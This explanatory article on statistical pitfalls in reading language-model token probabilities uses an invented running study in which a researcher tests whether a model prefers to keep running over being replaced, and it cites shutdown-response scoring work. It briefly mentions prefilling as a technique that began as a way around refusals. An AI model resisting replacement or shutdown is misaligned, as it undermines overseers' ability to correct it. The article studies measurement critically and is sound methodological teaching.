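# Overinterpreting token probabilities in language models

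## What a token score is and how it can mislead

A language model takes a text prompt and assigns a probability to every token, or fragment of text, that might come next. A chatbot writes its replies by using these probabilities to pick one token at a time. Many researchers study the probabilities instead of the reply because they give more detail. For example, a model may answer "Yes" whether the probability of "Yes" is 51% or 99%. Researchers use the probabilities to infer what a model prefers or believes, and which things it associates with each other. Overinterpreting token probabilities means drawing such a conclusion from a pattern that chance, the wording of the prompt or the choice of tokens would explain equally well.

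The mistake is easy to make because there are so many probabilities to choose from. A single prompt yields one for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens, without extra computation, and the researcher may report only two of them.

### From logits to log-odds

Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and predicts. A token can be a word, part of a word, a string of digits or a punctuation mark. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and many newer models have well over 100,000. A space at the front usually makes a different token, so " Yes" and "Yes" have separate entries and separate probabilities. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) scored a small model's choice between options A and B, and had to add the scores of two tokens for each letter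 (numbers 32 and 357 for A, 33 and 417 for B).

*What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings of tokens. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If " New" has probability 0.1 after some prompt and " York" has probability 0.6 after that, then " New York" has probability 0.06.

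The model first computes a logit for each token, a raw number that can be negative and has no upper limit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with logits of 2 for " Yes", 1 for " No" and 0 for " Maybe". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each probability depends on every logit because they all share the same sum. If the logit of " Maybe" rises from 0 to 2, the probability of " Yes" falls from 0.67 to 0.42, although the logit of " Yes" has not changed.

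A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. The " Yes" in the toy example has a log-probability of −0.41, and a token with probability 0.0001 has a log-probability of −9.21. Logarithms make tiny probabilities easier to read, and they let us score a string by adding its tokens' log-probabilities instead of multiplying their probabilities.

The log-odds of one token over another is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For " Yes" over " No" in the toy example it is exactly 1, the difference between the two logits, because the shared sum cancels:

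$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{Yes}}}{p_{\text{No}}} = z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}$$

A value of 0 means the two tokens are equally probable, and 0.69 means the first is twice as probable as the second. Some researchers express the same comparison as a share, $p_{\text{Yes}}/(p_{\text{Yes}}+p_{\text{No}})$, which is 0.73 in the toy example. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) uses this share as its outcome. Each of these is a token score, which is a number computed from the probabilities of chosen tokens and used as evidence about the model.

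### A running example

The following study and its numbers are invented. A researcher suspects that a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a preference about being replaced. She writes twelve short scenes in which the model is working on a task, each ending "Would you like to carry on? Answer Yes or No." Each scene has two versions, one with a sentence announcing that a newer model will replace this one next week and one without it.

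Her score for each version is the log-odds of " Yes" over " No" as the next token. In the third scene, the model gives both tokens a probability of 0.30 after the plain version, so the score is 0. After the version with the replacement sentence, it gives " Yes" 0.40 and " No" 0.22, for a score of 0.60, so the difference for that pair is 0.6. Her twelve differences are 0.9, −0.2, 0.6, 0.3, 1.1, 0.1, −0.4, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.2. Ten are positive, and the mean is 0.40, enough to turn an even split into roughly 60 to 40. She concludes that the model would rather keep running than be replaced by its successor.

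Davaripour's score was the logit of the answer that keeps a process running minus the logit of the answer that accepts its shutdown. Davaripour interprets this score cautiously, writing that the labels describe behaviour in the task and imply no motive or desire for self-preservation.

### Three ways for the conclusion to fail

The difference may be due to chance. Across her twelve scenes, the differences range from −0.4 to 1.1, so the scene matters a good deal. Twelve other scenes, set in a hospital instead of a warehouse or with the replacement sentence nearer the end, might average close to zero.

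The difference may also be real but not specific to " Yes" and " No". Suppose she runs the same calculation for " North" over " South" and gets 0.45, then tries a few hundred other arbitrary pairs and finds that shifts of this size are common. An added sentence can change logits across the vocabulary. Testing more scenes would not expose this error, because the shifts in " Yes" and " North" would both remain even with a thousand scenes.

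The remaining possibility is that the difference is real but confined to yes-or-no answers, and reflects something other than a preference. A model's "yes" or "no" can reflect conventions for answering questions as well as a judgment. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages to questions about moral stories for *Same Judgment, Different Yes*. After plain questions, all 48 combinations of model and language leaned towards "no", whichever way the question was worded. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also found a lean towards "no", though *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that the direction depends on the model.

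A constant lean would cancel when the researcher subtracts one version of a scene from the other, but a lean that varies with the wording would not. When Huang and colleagues asked negative questions ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"), interpreting the opening "yes" or "no" the same way every time contradicted the rest of the sentence in 31.3% of replies, compared with 3.3% after plain questions. The full sentences still agreed closely with the judgments that the models gave in free sentences, so the judgment had stayed much the same while the meaning of "yes" had changed. The researcher's replacement sentence is not a negation, and nobody has shown that it has this effect, but she could not tell from a score based on " Yes" alone whether the judgment or the meaning of "yes" had changed.

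Even without answering habits, a probability can mean more than one thing. In Wagner and Abend's example of a biased coin, the probability a model gives to "heads" might estimate how often people write that a coin landed heads, or how often this coin does land heads. It might also be a best guess, in which case the likelier side should get all the probability. They argue that researchers often treat these as the same and so misread their results. In the invented study, " Yes" might gain probability because fictional characters who face replacement tend to insist on carrying on, or because a deadline makes it the obliging reply. Neither would be a preference in the sense she intends.

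Distinguishing the errors is useful because they need different remedies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on research into how neural networks work, draws a similar distinction between estimation error and a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. Standard statistical methods address estimation error, but they cannot turn a measurement of answering style into a measurement of preference.

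### Why a fixed model still poses a statistical problem

A natural objection to talking about chance here is that the model's probabilities are fixed for a given input. If the researcher runs her 24 prompts again tomorrow, she will get 0.40 again, so there seems to be nothing to test.

If her claim were only about those 24 prompts, she could report the number and stop. But her claim is about what the model does when it reads about its replacement, and the twelve scenes are only a sample of the ways that could be described. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) formalizes this for test questions by treating them as random draws from a larger, unseen population of questions, so the average over the draws is an uncertain estimate of the population average. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) also distinguishes the variation that comes from running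 a model again from the variation that comes from asking new questions. When the probabilities are fixed, only the variation from rerunning the model disappears.

One person wrote the scenes, probably in one sitting, rather than drawing them at random from a real population. They therefore resemble each other more than independent draws would, which makes the usual error bars too narrow. On two widely used tests, Miller found that standard errors that account for related questions can be more than three times as large as those that don't.

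In 1973 the psychologist of language Herbert Clark described this problem as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers tested a few words and presented the results as findings about the whole language, when they held only for those words. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) applies the point to language models. An earlier study had taken 100 school mathematics problems, made 50 variants of each with new names and numbers, and reported that 25 models did worse on the variants. Długosz and colleagues re-ran 20 of the models with a statistical method that lets the problems differ in difficulty, and found a significant change in only 8. The other 12 may still have a weakness that 100 problems are too few to reveal, but the original evidence did not establish it.

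The tokens a researcher scores are also only a sample of those that could express the same attitude. " Yes" and " No" stand in for willingness and reluctance, which a model could equally express through " Sure", " Gladly" or " I". If the pattern holds for " Yes" but not for its near-synonyms, the researcher has learned about that token rather than about the model's willingness.

### Significance, many tests and forking paths

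To judge whether chance could have produced a result, a researcher needs a null, a description of what the score would look like if the claimed pattern were absent. The p-value is the probability, under that null, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. By convention, a result is significant when p is below 0.05. For the running example, a simple null is that the replacement sentence is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, independently in each scene. Under this null, ten or more of the twelve differences would fall on the same side 3.9% of the time, so the result is significant. Because this calculation assumes the null is true, 3.9% is not the probability that the result is due to chance. That misreading is common and appears even in the opening of *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (Gelman and Loken, 2014).

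At a threshold of 0.05, one in twenty null patterns will pass on average. That is tolerable for a single test, but when a researcher tests many patterns, a situation called multiple comparisons, some will pass by chance. Testing each of the 100,000 tokens in the invented model would yield an average of 5,000 significant results, even if the replacement sentence had no systematic effect on any token.

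A brain scan of a dead salmon is the standard illustration of how running many tests without correction produces false positives. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put the salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner divides the volume into small cubes called voxels, and the researchers tested whether the signal in each one changed while a photograph was on display. Out of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. With no signal anywhere, about eight would pass on average, and false positives tend to cluster because neighbouring voxels share noise. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a much laxer threshold.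 In the later journal version, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 brain-imaging studies of the relevant kind in the 2008 issues of *NeuroImage* and found that 67 had reported results without such a correction. In AI research, a language model with random weights can serve the same purpose as the salmon.

A researcher who tests 8,064 voxels can count the tests, but the problem of multiple tests is harder to recognize when the researcher runs only one. Gelman and Loken (2013) named this problem in *The garden of forking paths*. They think most researchers compute a single test but choose its details after seeing the data, so different data would have led to a different test. This falls between fixing a test in advance and fishing, which means deliberately running many tests and reporting the best. When the choice of test depends on the data, the chance of a false positive depends on all the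 tests the researcher might have run, even without fishing.

One of Gelman and Loken's cases resembles the choice of tokens. Two psychologists had reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. When criticized, the psychologists replied that they had set out to test exactly one hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken accepted this. But the hypothesis did not determine the analysis. A pattern in red alone or in pink alone would also have fit the theory, and another team, publishing in the same journal in the same year, had defined the fertile days differently.

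The researcher with the twelve scenes faces similar choices, and at each one she would feel that the data left her only one sensible option. If comparing " Yes" with " No" had shown nothing, she might have counted " Sure" together with " Yes", which is reasonable because they mean the same thing. If the score had fallen instead of risen, she could have written that the model accepts its replacement, or is resigned to it. If two scenes had looked garbled, she would have dropped them.

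Gelman and Loken argue that a study can be faulted for analyses nobody ran, because a p-value is itself a statement about data nobody saw. Anyone who relies on one therefore has to say what they would have done with such data. In *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, Gelman (2016) applied this argument to the American Statistical Association's request that researchers disclose how many analyses they had conducted. He argued that disclosure is not enough, because the analyses they would have conducted on different data also count.

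Experiments on language models involve more choices than most experiments, and trying a different one takes seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The study ran 2,430 specifications, each a complete set of choices about the model, the prompt and the analysis. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher who reported only one specification could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse effect.

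Gelman and Loken concede that forking paths are less of a problem when the true effect is large and the measurements are precise, but twelve scenes with differences between −0.4 and 1.1 do not meet that description.

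## Choosing the score

The researcher with the twelve scenes scored " Yes" against " No" because she had asked for one of those words. Many answers are longer than one token or have several spellings, and there is more than one way to combine their token probabilities into a single score. The choice of method can change which answer scores highest.

Suppose she drops the instruction to answer Yes or No and compares two replies to "Would you like to carry on?" Answer A is " Gladly", one token with a log-probability of −3.0. Answer B is " I would not", three tokens with log-probabilities of −1.5, −1.0 and −1.0, each given the tokens before it.

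### First token or whole answer

The quickest score uses only the first token of each answer, $w_1$, after the prompt $c$:

$$s_{\text{first}} = \ln p(w_1 \mid c)$$

B scores higher here, −1.5 against −3.0. This method takes little compute because processing the prompt once gives a score for every possible first token. *First Token Probability Guided RAG for Telecom Question Answering* (2025) applied it to multiple-choice questions and found that answers with a higher first-token probability were more likely to be right.

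In the example it is a poor guide, because " I" is also the first token of " I would love to". The alternative is to score the whole answer by adding up its log-probabilities:

$$s_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(w_t \mid c, w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

A now has the higher summed log probability, −3.0 against −3.5, or 0.050 against 0.030 as probabilities. The sum is the right score for measuring how likely the model is to write exactly these words. However, the score for " I would not" also includes cases where the model continues with " mind at all". Including the full stop in both answers excludes such continuations.

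### Sum or per-token mean

Each extra token multiplies the probability of an answer by a number below 1, so the sum tends to favour short answers. Dividing by the number of tokens, $n$, offsets this:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\, s_{\text{sum}}$$

The mean for B is −1.17, so B beats A again.

The mean is also biased, towards answers whose later tokens are easy to guess. Suppose a model assigns log probabilities of −3.0 to " Boston", −4.0 to " San" and −0.02 to " Francisco" after " San". The mean for " San Francisco" is −2.01, which is higher than the score for " Boston", although the model is nearly three times as likely to write " Boston". The second token adds almost no information, but averaging it in halves the penalty for the first. The number of tokens in an answer also depends on the model's vocabulary, which has little to do with meaning. This problem arises in the dispute over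 animal and number tokens, where the number strings have unequal lengths.

Some researchers use the mean log-probability of a model's tokens to measure its confidence. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) takes the mean over nearly all the tokens that a model writes in a given test environment, and interprets a lower value as greater uncertainty. But this mean depends on the model's choice of phrasing as well as its choice of conclusion. It could be low even when the model is certain of a result, because the model could word the sentence reporting it in many ways.

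### Raw or corrected for the prior

Some answers are common after almost any prompt, and a high score for one of them may have nothing to do with the question. A prior-corrected score subtracts the log-probability that the answer $a$ has after a stripped-down prompt $c_0$:

$$s_{\text{prior}} = \ln p(a \mid c) - \ln p(a \mid c_0)$$

Suppose that without the scene and the question, " Gladly" scores −6.0 and " I would not" scores −4.5. The corrected scores are then 3.0 and 1.0. A's lead grows from 0.5 to 2.0 because " Gladly" is the rarer phrase, and the scene and question raised its score more.

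The corrected score measures how much the prompt raised the probability of an answer, so a very rare answer can score highest even if the model would almost never write it. The score also depends on what the researcher chooses to leave in $c_0$. Her original study already included a correction of this kind, because her result for each scene was a difference between two versions.

### Answer label or answer text

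She could instead list both answers in the prompt as options A and B, and compare the probabilities of the two letters. The model's choice is then the label with the highest probability:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{t \in \{A, B, \ldots\}} p(t \mid c)$$

Each option's letter is normally one token, so the first-token score, the sum and the mean are the same. The score also no longer depends on how common the answer's wording is. But the model has to match each letter to its option, and it may favour a letter or a position in the list regardless of the options' content. Researchers therefore present the options in several orders and average the results.

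### One spelling or all of them

A single letter can be more than one token, depending on whether the token includes a leading space. If a prompt ends in "Answer:", the next token could be " D", with the space included. If the prompt already ends in a space, the researcher would score "D" instead. In *Mind the Gap*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025) found that published studies were split between the two conventions, and compared them on 15 models.

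On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 fields, every model scored higher when the space before the answer letter was part of the letter's token, and the difference was significant for 13 of them. Most of the gains were below three percentage points, but they changed which model came first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led by 82.31% to 81.93% when the letter was scored without the space, and Qwen 2.5 72B led by 83.24% to 82.60% when the space was included. On another test, which measures how well models choose a sensible continuation of a passage, the choice of token made a difference of over 11 points for Qwen 2.5 72B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend scoring the letter together with its space, which is also how a tokenizer would normally split the completed line.

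A researcher who doesn't want to bet on one spelling can add up the probabilities of all the variants in a set $V$:

$$s_{\text{variants}} = \ln \sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid c)$$

If " Yes" has probability 0.30, " yes" 0.10 and "Yes" 0.05, the total for yes is 0.45. The probabilities have to be added before taking the logarithm, because adding the log-probabilities would give the log-probability of writing all three in a row, if the three were independent.

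The same logic would extend the set to every string with the same meaning. But *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026), the current version of the position paper behind the coin example, points out that it is unclear whether "probably heads" should count towards "heads", and if so, how much.

### No method wins throughout

These choices combine into sixteen scores, twelve for answer texts and four for labels. In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much such choices matter. They used 20 to 40 questions for each of seven kinds of language that require people to look beyond the literal meaning, including irony, metaphor, deceit and indirect requests. The models were two versions of GPT-3.5, a small Llama 2 and a small FLAN-T5.

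They compared five ways to find out which answer a model had chosen. In one, they let the model write freely and classified the reply by hand. In the others, they scored the answer texts, scored the labels, asked the model to rate each answer on a five-point scale, or measured how similar its internal representations of the question and answer were. For the text and label methods, they also compared several of the formulas above.

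Label scoring gave the best and most stable results overall, but one of the two GPT-3.5 models did better with free writing, and even with text scoring, than with label scoring. For the other, the best method was text scoring, label scoring or free writing, depending on the kind of question. Ratings and similarity generally did worse. The choice of method seemed to matter more for the weaker models.

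The models are now old, and OpenAI had withdrawn two of them by the time the paper appeared. But *Mind the Gap* shows that a much smaller choice still changes rankings among newer models. The choice of method is therefore another analysis decision that can change the results, and Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest choosing the analysis in advance.

Both studies had an answer key, and finding more right answers is a reason to prefer one score over another. The researcher with the twelve scenes has no key, because nobody knows whether the model "really" prefers to carry on. Choosing the scoring rule that shows the largest preference would be circular, but she could test her rule on similar questions with known answers, such as whether a character in the scene has said that he wants to stop.

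### When the first token is not the answer

Using a first-token score assumes that the model is about to give its answer. Chat models often begin with "Sure" or "I" instead, or decline to answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written response. They gave six chat models 414 survey questions on public issues, each with the options in ten different orders, and used a trained classifier to identify the written choices.

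Llama 2 7B had the worst mismatch on the survey questions, at 66.2%, compared with 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals explained much of the mismatch, but a considerable amount remained. Telling the model to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for most models but didn't eliminate it. Showing an example that ended in "Answer: C" increased it for five of the six. With that example, Llama 2 70B gave C the highest probability about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

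On MMLU, the 7B model's written answer differed from its first-token answer on 51.4% of questions, though accuracy was 41.0% for written answers and 34.9% for first-token answers. Two methods can therefore produce similar averages while disagreeing on half of the questions. The model also refused to answer every MMLU question about moral scenarios, whereas a score based only on the option letters would have recorded an answer to each one.

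Wang and colleagues had the model write its most likely token at each step. If replies are sampled at random instead, some mismatch between them and the probability test is unavoidable. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) derives the minimum mismatch for tests of which pronouns a model uses. For example, if a pronoun has a probability of 0.7, a probability test would always rank it first, but about three in ten sampled replies would use another.

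Written answers also seem steadier than first-token choices. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the options, written answers varied less for every model but one. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that they were also more robust to other changes in the prompt, except in a model whose first token and written answer already agreed.

One remedy is to write the beginning of the model's reply for it. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) started each reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:" and then scored the next token. This addresses replies that don't open with an option, and also replies such as "A possible answer could be C", where the opening "A" is an article but matches a valid label. Average accuracy across 14 tests rose by 1.8 to 25.9 points, depending on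 the model, but Gemma 7B fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on a test of moral decisions. The technique began as a way to get around models' refusals, so in a study of attitudes it could hide the refusals that Wang and colleagues counted.

The problem has not gone away with newer models. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, showed models a multiple-choice question ending in an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of 100 readers, given only a short note about the passage, would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. They turned the probabilities of the five numbers into a forecast by taking a weighted average:

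$$\bar{x} = \frac{\sum_o x_o\, p_o}{\sum_o p_o}$$

Here $x_o$ is the number that option $o$ stands for and $p_o$ is its probability. Because of the division, the formula gives an ordinary-looking forecast even when the probabilities are tiny. For 118 of the 120 prompts in one set, Qwen3-4B's most likely next token was an answer letter. The model was answering the quoted question first, and the five numbers together typically had a probability of about $10^{-15}$.

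Guo and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the forecasts ranked cases where a reader was right above cases where the reader was wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average for three Qwen3 models was 0.493. It rose to 0.615 when the reply began with "Out of 100 such readers, about", with the options and the formula unchanged. Even with this better ranking, the forecasts had a slightly higher squared error than always forecasting 50%.

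Their diagnostic is the option mass, the total probability of the options' distinct first tokens, $F$:

$$\mu(c) = \sum_{t \in F} p(t \mid c)$$

If the combined probability of " Yes" and " No" is below 0.5, the next token is more likely than not to be something else. In the researcher's third scene, the combined probability was 0.60 in one version and 0.62 in the other, so her original score passes.

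A low option mass is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a score has failed. Guo and colleagues also examined a widely available tool that asks a model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as its confidence. For the Qwen3 models, "True" and "False" together typically had a probability below one in ten million. The probability of "True" alone ranked right answers no better than chance, but dividing it by the combined probability of both words gave an AUC of 0.660 on MMLU and 0.860 on a trivia test. The ratio between two very improbable tokens can therefore still be informative, but an answer key was needed to establish this.

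A high option mass can also mislead. In a prompt that asked for a rating, Guo and colleagues put a space before each of the five possible ratings, and the option mass on Qwen3-4B rose from almost nothing to 0.994. The tokenizer had split off the space, so all five ratings shared a first token and received the same score. The researchers recommend checking that the options' first tokens differ, finding the most likely token in the whole vocabulary, and letting the model continue from that token to see what it is answering.

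A high first-token probability may also reflect only a habit of phrasing. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gives a probability of 0.995 to its most likely first token on school mathematics problems. It solved nearly as many problems when the experimenters forced it to start with less likely tokens. When a model works through a problem in writing, the first token reveals little about its final answer.

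### Running the same query again

The first section treated a model's probabilities as fixed for a given prompt. That is a reasonable assumption for a model on the researcher's own computer with its settings held constant, but it can fail for a commercial service. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to grade journal articles from one to four stars, and recorded the probabilities of the grades. For one article, five identical queries gave these results:

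| Run | Three stars | Four stars | Log-odds of three over four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 2.20 |
| 2 | 82% | 18% | 1.52 |
| 3 | 92% | 8% | 2.44 |
| 4 | 82% | 18% | 1.52 |
| 5 | 92% | 8% | 2.44 |

The written reply was the same in runs 2 to 5. Thelwall and Yang attribute such variation to unidentified random factors. The log-odds, calculated here from their rounded percentages, differ by up to 0.93 between runs, more than twice the average effect of 0.40 in the invented study. If the researcher had used this service and run each version of a scene once, a difference of that size could have appeared with no change to the prompt. She would need to run every prompt several times, alternating between the two versions, and report how much the score varies between runs of the same prompt.

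This one article illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Thelwall and Yang write that the probabilities were often the same from run to run. The service also returned only the five most likely tokens at each position, and Thelwall and Yang assigned a probability of zero to any grade not on that list. This hardly affects a weighted average, but it means the log-odds of a missing token can't be computed.

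### What the score can mean

Wagner and Abend argue that researchers should not use token probabilities as estimates of how likely events are. They compare two prompts: the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet", and a question that quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to come next. After the first prompt, the probability of "are" should match how often people continue the sentence that way. After the second, it should be close to 1 if "are" is the most common continuation, because "are" is then the correct answer. Wagner and Abend therefore do not expect the two probabilities to match, whereas an earlier study treated a gap between them as a defect in the model.

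Wagner and Abend set out two conditions under which the probability of an answer to a question about the world would equal the probability of the event. The model's estimate of the event's probability must be correct, and the model must give each answer as often as that estimate implies. The second condition conflicts with answering well, because the best guess is always the more likely answer, as in the coin example. Training that rewards good answers pushes a model towards such guesses, so Wagner and Abend regard much of what others call overconfidence as a category error. Text that makes no predictions has a different problem, because people leave out what is obvious. Earlier researchers found that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because few writers mention that a banana is yellow.

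Their alternative is to ask the model to state a probability in its reply. Even a model trained only for accuracy then does best by stating the probability it has estimated. They concede that models often do this badly. For example, when Thelwall and Yang asked for the percentage chance of each grade, more than half of the replies gave the same four numbers: 10, 20, 40 and 30. Averages based on those percentages tracked human assessments of research quality much less closely than averages based on token probabilities, which did best in 24 of 34 fields.

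Wagner and Abend would answer that better training can fix a model's stated probabilities, whereas token probabilities estimate the wrong quantity. That is a fair long-term defence of their proposal, but someone who needs to rank articles today should use whichever score ranks them better, which in this study was the token score. This result is compatible with their argument, because a score can put cases in the right order without being the probability of anything. Given their argument, though, no one should read a token probability of 0.7 as a 70% belief without further evidence.

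Comparisons between closely matched sentences have a firmer basis. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, asked when a model's probabilities reveal what it has learned about grammar. They treat a sentence $s$ as the product of a message $m$ that someone wants to convey and of whether the speaker follows the rules of grammar ($g = 1$) or makes an error ($g = 0$):

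$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

An unlikely message can therefore make a grammatical sentence less probable than an ungrammatical one. GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon. Similarly, a model may have learned the grammar and still give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia".

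The solution is to compare a grammatical sentence with a version of the same message that contains a single error. Suppose speakers make an error with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and there are $K$ equally likely errors to make. The grammatical sentence then has a probability of about $P(m)(1-\varepsilon)$, and the faulty one about $P(m)(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon/K$. In the difference between their log-probabilities the message cancels:

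$$\ln P(s) - \ln P(s') \approx \ln\frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

This holds only to the extent that the two sentences share a message. The framework also assumes that each message has exactly one grammatical form, which is a simplification.

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The two sentences in a pair should have correlated log-probabilities, because they share a message. The difference between their log-probabilities should correlate with the difference in how acceptable people find them. No single cut-off should cleanly separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences across different messages. Critics had taken the lack of such a cut-off as evidence that models don't know grammar. Hu and colleagues report that the data supported all three predictions.

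Hu and colleagues hold the message constant to isolate the grammar. A researcher studying a preference instead needs two answers that differ in message and as little as possible in anything else. " Gladly" and " I would not" are a poor pair because they also differ in length, formality and how common they are. " Continue" and " Stop" would be a better pair if each is a single token and the prompt mentions both.

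## Why other tokens and prompts show patterns too

An edit to a prompt that shifts the log-odds between two tokens, even a well-matched pair such as " Continue" and " Stop", will usually shift the log-odds of thousands of other pairs too. This happens because the probabilities have to sum to one and the model computes all its logits from a single list of numbers. Adding even one sentence also usually changes several properties of the prompt at once.

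### Probabilities that sum to one

In the toy vocabulary of the first section, the tokens had logits of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose an edit to the prompt raises the logit of " Yes" by 1 and leaves the other two alone:

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Yes" | 2 | 0.665 | 3 | 0.844 |
| " No" | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.114 |
| " Maybe" | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.042 |

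" No" and " Maybe" both lose more than half their probability, although their logits haven't changed. The odds of " No" over " Maybe" stay at 2.72 to 1. Someone who tracked only " Maybe" might report that the edit had made the model less hesitant, when the edit had only raised the logit of " Yes".

In general, when the logit of token $k$ rises by $\delta$, the probability of every other token shrinks by the same factor:

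$$\frac{1}{1 + p_k\,(e^{\delta} - 1)}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ before the change. In the table, the factor is 0.47. If " Yes" had started at 0.001 instead of 0.665, the factor would be 0.998, so the effect matters mainly when an edit changes the probability of a token that was already likely.

In the researcher's third scene, the combined probability of " Yes" and " No" rose from 0.60 to 0.62, which left 0.38 instead of 0.40 for the other 99,998 tokens. If the logits of those other tokens had not moved, each token would have lost exactly 5% of its probability. A test that looked only at the direction of change would show a fall for all 99,998, even though each loss was small.

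Log-odds avoid this problem, but it affects the probability and log-probability of a single token, as well as the summed or mean log-probability of a longer answer.

### One hidden vector behind every logit

Log-odds give no protection against the other source of shared movement. Before a model computes any logits, it condenses the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, $h$. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, write the last step as

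$$z = Wh$$

where $z$ is the list of all the logits and $W$ is a table of weights with one row for each token. The logit of token $i$ is the dot product of its row $w_i$ with $h$, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. If an edit changes $h$ by $\Delta h$, the logit of token $i$ therefore changes by $w_i \cdot \Delta h$, and the log-odds of token $i$ over token $j$ change by

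$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot \Delta h$$

Suppose the hidden vector had only two entries, and the replacement sentence changed them by 0.5 and −0.2. With these invented rows, four logits would change as follows:

| Token | Output row | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| " Yes" | (1.0, 0.3) | 0.44 |
| " No" | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.04 |
| " North" | (0.6, −0.4) | 0.38 |
| " South" | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.07 |

The log-odds of " Yes" over " No" rise by 0.40, and those of " North" over " South" by 0.45. A single change in $h$ is enough to produce both shifts from the first section.

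Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Kadav and colleagues point out that subtracting the same vector from every row of $W$ does not change any of the probabilities, because it shifts every logit by the same amount. That amount can vary from prompt to prompt, so two versions of a model could give identical probabilities after every prompt and still show different patterns in the raw logit of " Yes". Anyone who uses the raw logit of one token as a score may be studying a pattern that has no effect on what the model writes.

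### Why so many tokens share so few dimensions

Real hidden vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but vocabularies are far larger. *VASAE* (2026) gives 768 entries for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and hidden vectors with 2,880 entries, or about 70 tokens per entry.

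One reason is that more dimensions take more memory and computation. $W$ has a weight for every combination of token and dimension, which makes 579 million weights for gpt-oss. If every token had its own dimension, $W$ would need 40 billion, nearly twice the 20.9 billion parameters in the entire smaller gpt-oss model. The model also has to use all of $W$ for each token it writes.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) showed that this limits which sets of probabilities a model can express. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) describes the limit by stacking the logits for many prompts into a table, with one row per prompt and one column per token. The table's rank, the number of columns that vary independently, cannot exceed the length of the hidden vector, however many prompts are added. In gpt-oss, anyone who knew $W$ and the logits of 2,880 suitably chosen tokens could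 calculate the other 198,208. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) showed that log-probabilities have at most one more dimension, which comes from the shared sum. If a researcher finds the same pattern in fifty tokens, a single change in the hidden vector may therefore explain all of them.

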